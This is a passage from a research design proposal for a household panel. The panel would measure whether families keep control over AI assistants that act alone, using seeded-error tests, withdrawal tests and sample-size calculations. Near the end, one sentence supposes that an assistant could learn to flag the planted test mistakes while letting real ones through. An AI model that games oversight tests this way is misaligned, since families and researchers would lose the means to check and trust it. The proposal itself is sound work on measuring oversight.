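A panel for AI assistance could recruit families who want an assistant but have never let one act alone. Researchers would randomly assign most of them an assistant that can act alone on the kinds of decision they choose, and the rest one that only gives advice and prepares drafts. Comparing these groups would show the effects of delegation, and homes with no AI are becoming a less useful baseline. A smaller group of families without an assistant would still help show what both groups had lost, but such families tend to have lower incomes, so researchers would have to match them carefully with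 the other families.

| Source | What researchers collect | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Private interviews with each adult | Who decides, who could change or stop an action, how much control people feel they have, and who could help in an outage | Every three months |
| The assistant's log | Decisions by kind and stakes, approvals, overrides, settings and software version | Continuously, with monthly totals |
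| Seeded-error tests | Whether the family catches mistakes in drafts that cannot leave the house | A few drafts every three months |
| Withdrawal tests | A month's bills, a benefits letter and a complaint, done without AI | Every six months for half the families, and only at the start and end for the rest |
| Bank and agency records | Late fees, missed deadlines, wrong decisions and money repaid | Once a year |
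| A week of taking a task back | Whether the family can resume something it had delegated, and how long that takes | Once a year |

The last row adapts a recommendation by Moon and Boudreaux, who want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. A parent who makes mistakes on Monday but handles the bills smoothly by Friday has lost some practice but little control. A parent who still can't find the accounts by Friday would have serious trouble in an outage.

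### How many households it would take

The sample size needed depends on whether researchers are looking for a change in the average or for severe losses in a minority. To detect a change in the average, each group needs roughly 2(1.96 + 0.84)²*σ*²(1 − *ρ*²)/*Δ*² households, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores, *ρ* is the correlation between a household's first and last scores, and *Δ* is the difference to detect. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 give an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

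In the table below, *σ* is 20 and *ρ* is 0.8. A household's score is that of its most capable adult. A severe loss is a fall of at least 30 percent in that score, confirmed by a second test a month later. Illness, a new baby and bad luck on the tests cause some severe losses in any group, assumed here to affect 3 percent of households.

| Difference between the groups | Households that must finish, per group |
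|---|---|
| Average score lower by 4 points | About 140 |
| Average score lower by 2 points | About 565 |
| Severe losses in 7 percent of households instead of 3 percent | About 465 |
| Severe losses in 5 percent instead of 3 percent | About 1,500 |
| Average score lower by 0.1 points | More than 200,000 |

The last row shows the loss from the first example, measured by its effect on the mean. Nobody will run a study that large, but counting severe losses could reveal the same harm with fewer than 1,000 households.

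Testing a leading indicator takes more families, because the panel must include enough losses to predict. With about 60 losses, researchers could estimate the share that the indicator predicted to within 10 percentage points. They need another 60 to choose the threshold, because an indicator looks more accurate than it is on the families used to tune it. If 7 percent of families with assistants that act alone have a severe loss, researchers would need about 1,700 such families to observe 120 losses.

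To allow for 30 percent dropping out, the panel should start with about 2,450 such families and 665 in the comparison group, or roughly 3,100 in all. That should be enough to test one or two indicators properly, but if twenty were tested, one would probably seem to work by chance.

If only half of the families given permission to delegate did so, the difference in severe losses might shrink from 4 percentage points to 2, and the comparison group would need about 1,500 families at the end. This is a good reason to recruit people who already want the assistant.

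### Combining the measures

No single measure shows whether a household is gaining or losing control, but some combinations show it fairly clearly. In this table, "delegation" means the share of important decisions that the assistant makes alone.

| Delegation | Planted mistakes caught | Unaided skill | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Down | The family is losing control |
| Up | Steady or up | Steady or up | The family is gaining help and keeping control |
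| Up | Down | Steady | The family has stopped checking but could start again |
| Up | Steady | Down | The family still supervises the assistant but has less in reserve |
| Steady | Down | Down | Something other than delegation is probably responsible |

The second row includes families whose unaided skill was always low, such as parents who could never finish the benefit form alone but can now file it with help and explain what it says. That reading would be stronger if these families also got more wrong decisions corrected, or if more of their members could change a setting. If one parent's score rose while a grandmother in the same family lost access to her letters, researchers should report both.

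Adding the measures into one index would repeat the problem with national averages on a smaller scale. A family that missed more mistakes than last year could still get the same score because it finished its paperwork faster.

It would work better to flag a family when at least two of the three measures in the table worsen by more than a set amount. If each measure worsened that much by chance in 10 percent of households, independently of the others, at least two would do so in 2.8 percent. Requiring the same result six months later would reduce false alarms to fewer than one in 1,000 households. The real false-alarm rate would be higher, because an exhausted parent may do badly on all three measures for a whole year. Waiting for the second result would also shorten the warning by six months.

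### Privacy, missing families and moving targets

The panel would collect bank records, medical claims and evidence of family disagreements, so every adult should consent separately and children should be able to refuse. Software on the family's device could turn the assistant's log into monthly counts, so that researchers never see details such as a grandmother's diagnosis. Researchers should also promise not to share results with the benefits office, the company that makes the assistant or other members of the household. A parent who learned from a researcher that their partner felt powerless might make the situation worse.

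The panel could miss severe losses if the families who have them are more likely to drop out. Suppose 70 of 1,000 families have a severe loss, and 60 percent of them leave the study because they can't keep up with its requests. If 28 percent of the other families also leave, only 28 of the remaining 698 families have had a severe loss. The measured rate is then 4 percent instead of 7, only one point above the 3 percent expected without delegation. Researchers could offer families who leave a short, paid final test, and ask everyone at the start for permission to keep using their bank records if they leave. They should also show how the result would change if most of the missing families had lost control.

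The assistant will change during the study, so it helps to record the software version, and new families should join each year. In 2029, a family that joined in 2027 and one that joined in 2029 could be using the same software, so a difference between them is more likely to come from how long they have used the assistant. The first families to join may still differ from later ones in other ways.

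Even a successful indicator becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it, which economists call Goodhart's law. If a regulator rewarded companies for high override rates, a company could make a few obviously bad suggestions that everyone would reject. An agency judged on the share of appeals that succeed could discourage all but the strongest cases. The panel's results should therefore not decide anyone's payment or penalty. Its test letters should also stay secret, because an assistant could otherwise learn to warn users about the planted mistakes and still let ordinary ones through.

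Even real trends can be hard to explain, like the unexplained rise that Sharma and colleagues found in potentially disempowering conversations. A household panel that recorded only conversations would have the same difficulty, but one that also used tests, interviews and a comparison group could rule out some possible causes.

### The gaps that the UN's scientific panel identified

The UN's scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, released its first report on 1 July 2026. The United Nations (2026) said the report raises a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to make good decisions about AI but may lose the chance to act if they wait for conclusive evidence.

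The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gives seven examples of areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions. Three of them are the environment, the AI supply chain, and the malicious use of biology and chemistry. The other four are closer to the concerns of households:

- **Productivity:** whether savings on individual tasks will add up to gains for the whole economy.
- **Jobs:** what shape the effects on employment will take, including for people early in their careers.
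- **Governance:** whether existing rules and voluntary commitments work in practice.
- **People and society:** how AI affects autonomy, and how people's individual dealings with it lead to wider effects on society.

The UN panel says that existing evidence captures "snapshots" but not "the cumulative trajectory". A household panel is designed to record that trajectory for families. The UN panel also says that human oversight has not become a measurable requirement. A household panel could help here too, because the share of planted mistakes that people catch is one way to measure oversight.

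A household panel could not show on its own how changes at home affect society. It might show that thousands of families no longer notice what their assistants buy, but not whether shops have stopped responding to what people want. Researchers would need to link the panel's results to data on prices, products and companies. The UN panel says that national statistical systems need updating and should get more access to AI developers' data, in ways that protect privacy and keep costs down. Without that access, researchers would depend on each family to share its own log.

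A two-year panel that started in mid-2027 would not produce its main results until the second half of 2029. Tests on older technologies could begin sooner, because the records already exist. Researchers could also publish interim results from the panel every six months, if they announced in advance which changes would count as a warning. A weak warning could justify inexpensive steps that are easy to reverse, such as having the benefits office send important decisions to the claimant as well as to her AI assistant. Restrictions that took useful help away from families would need much stronger evidence.
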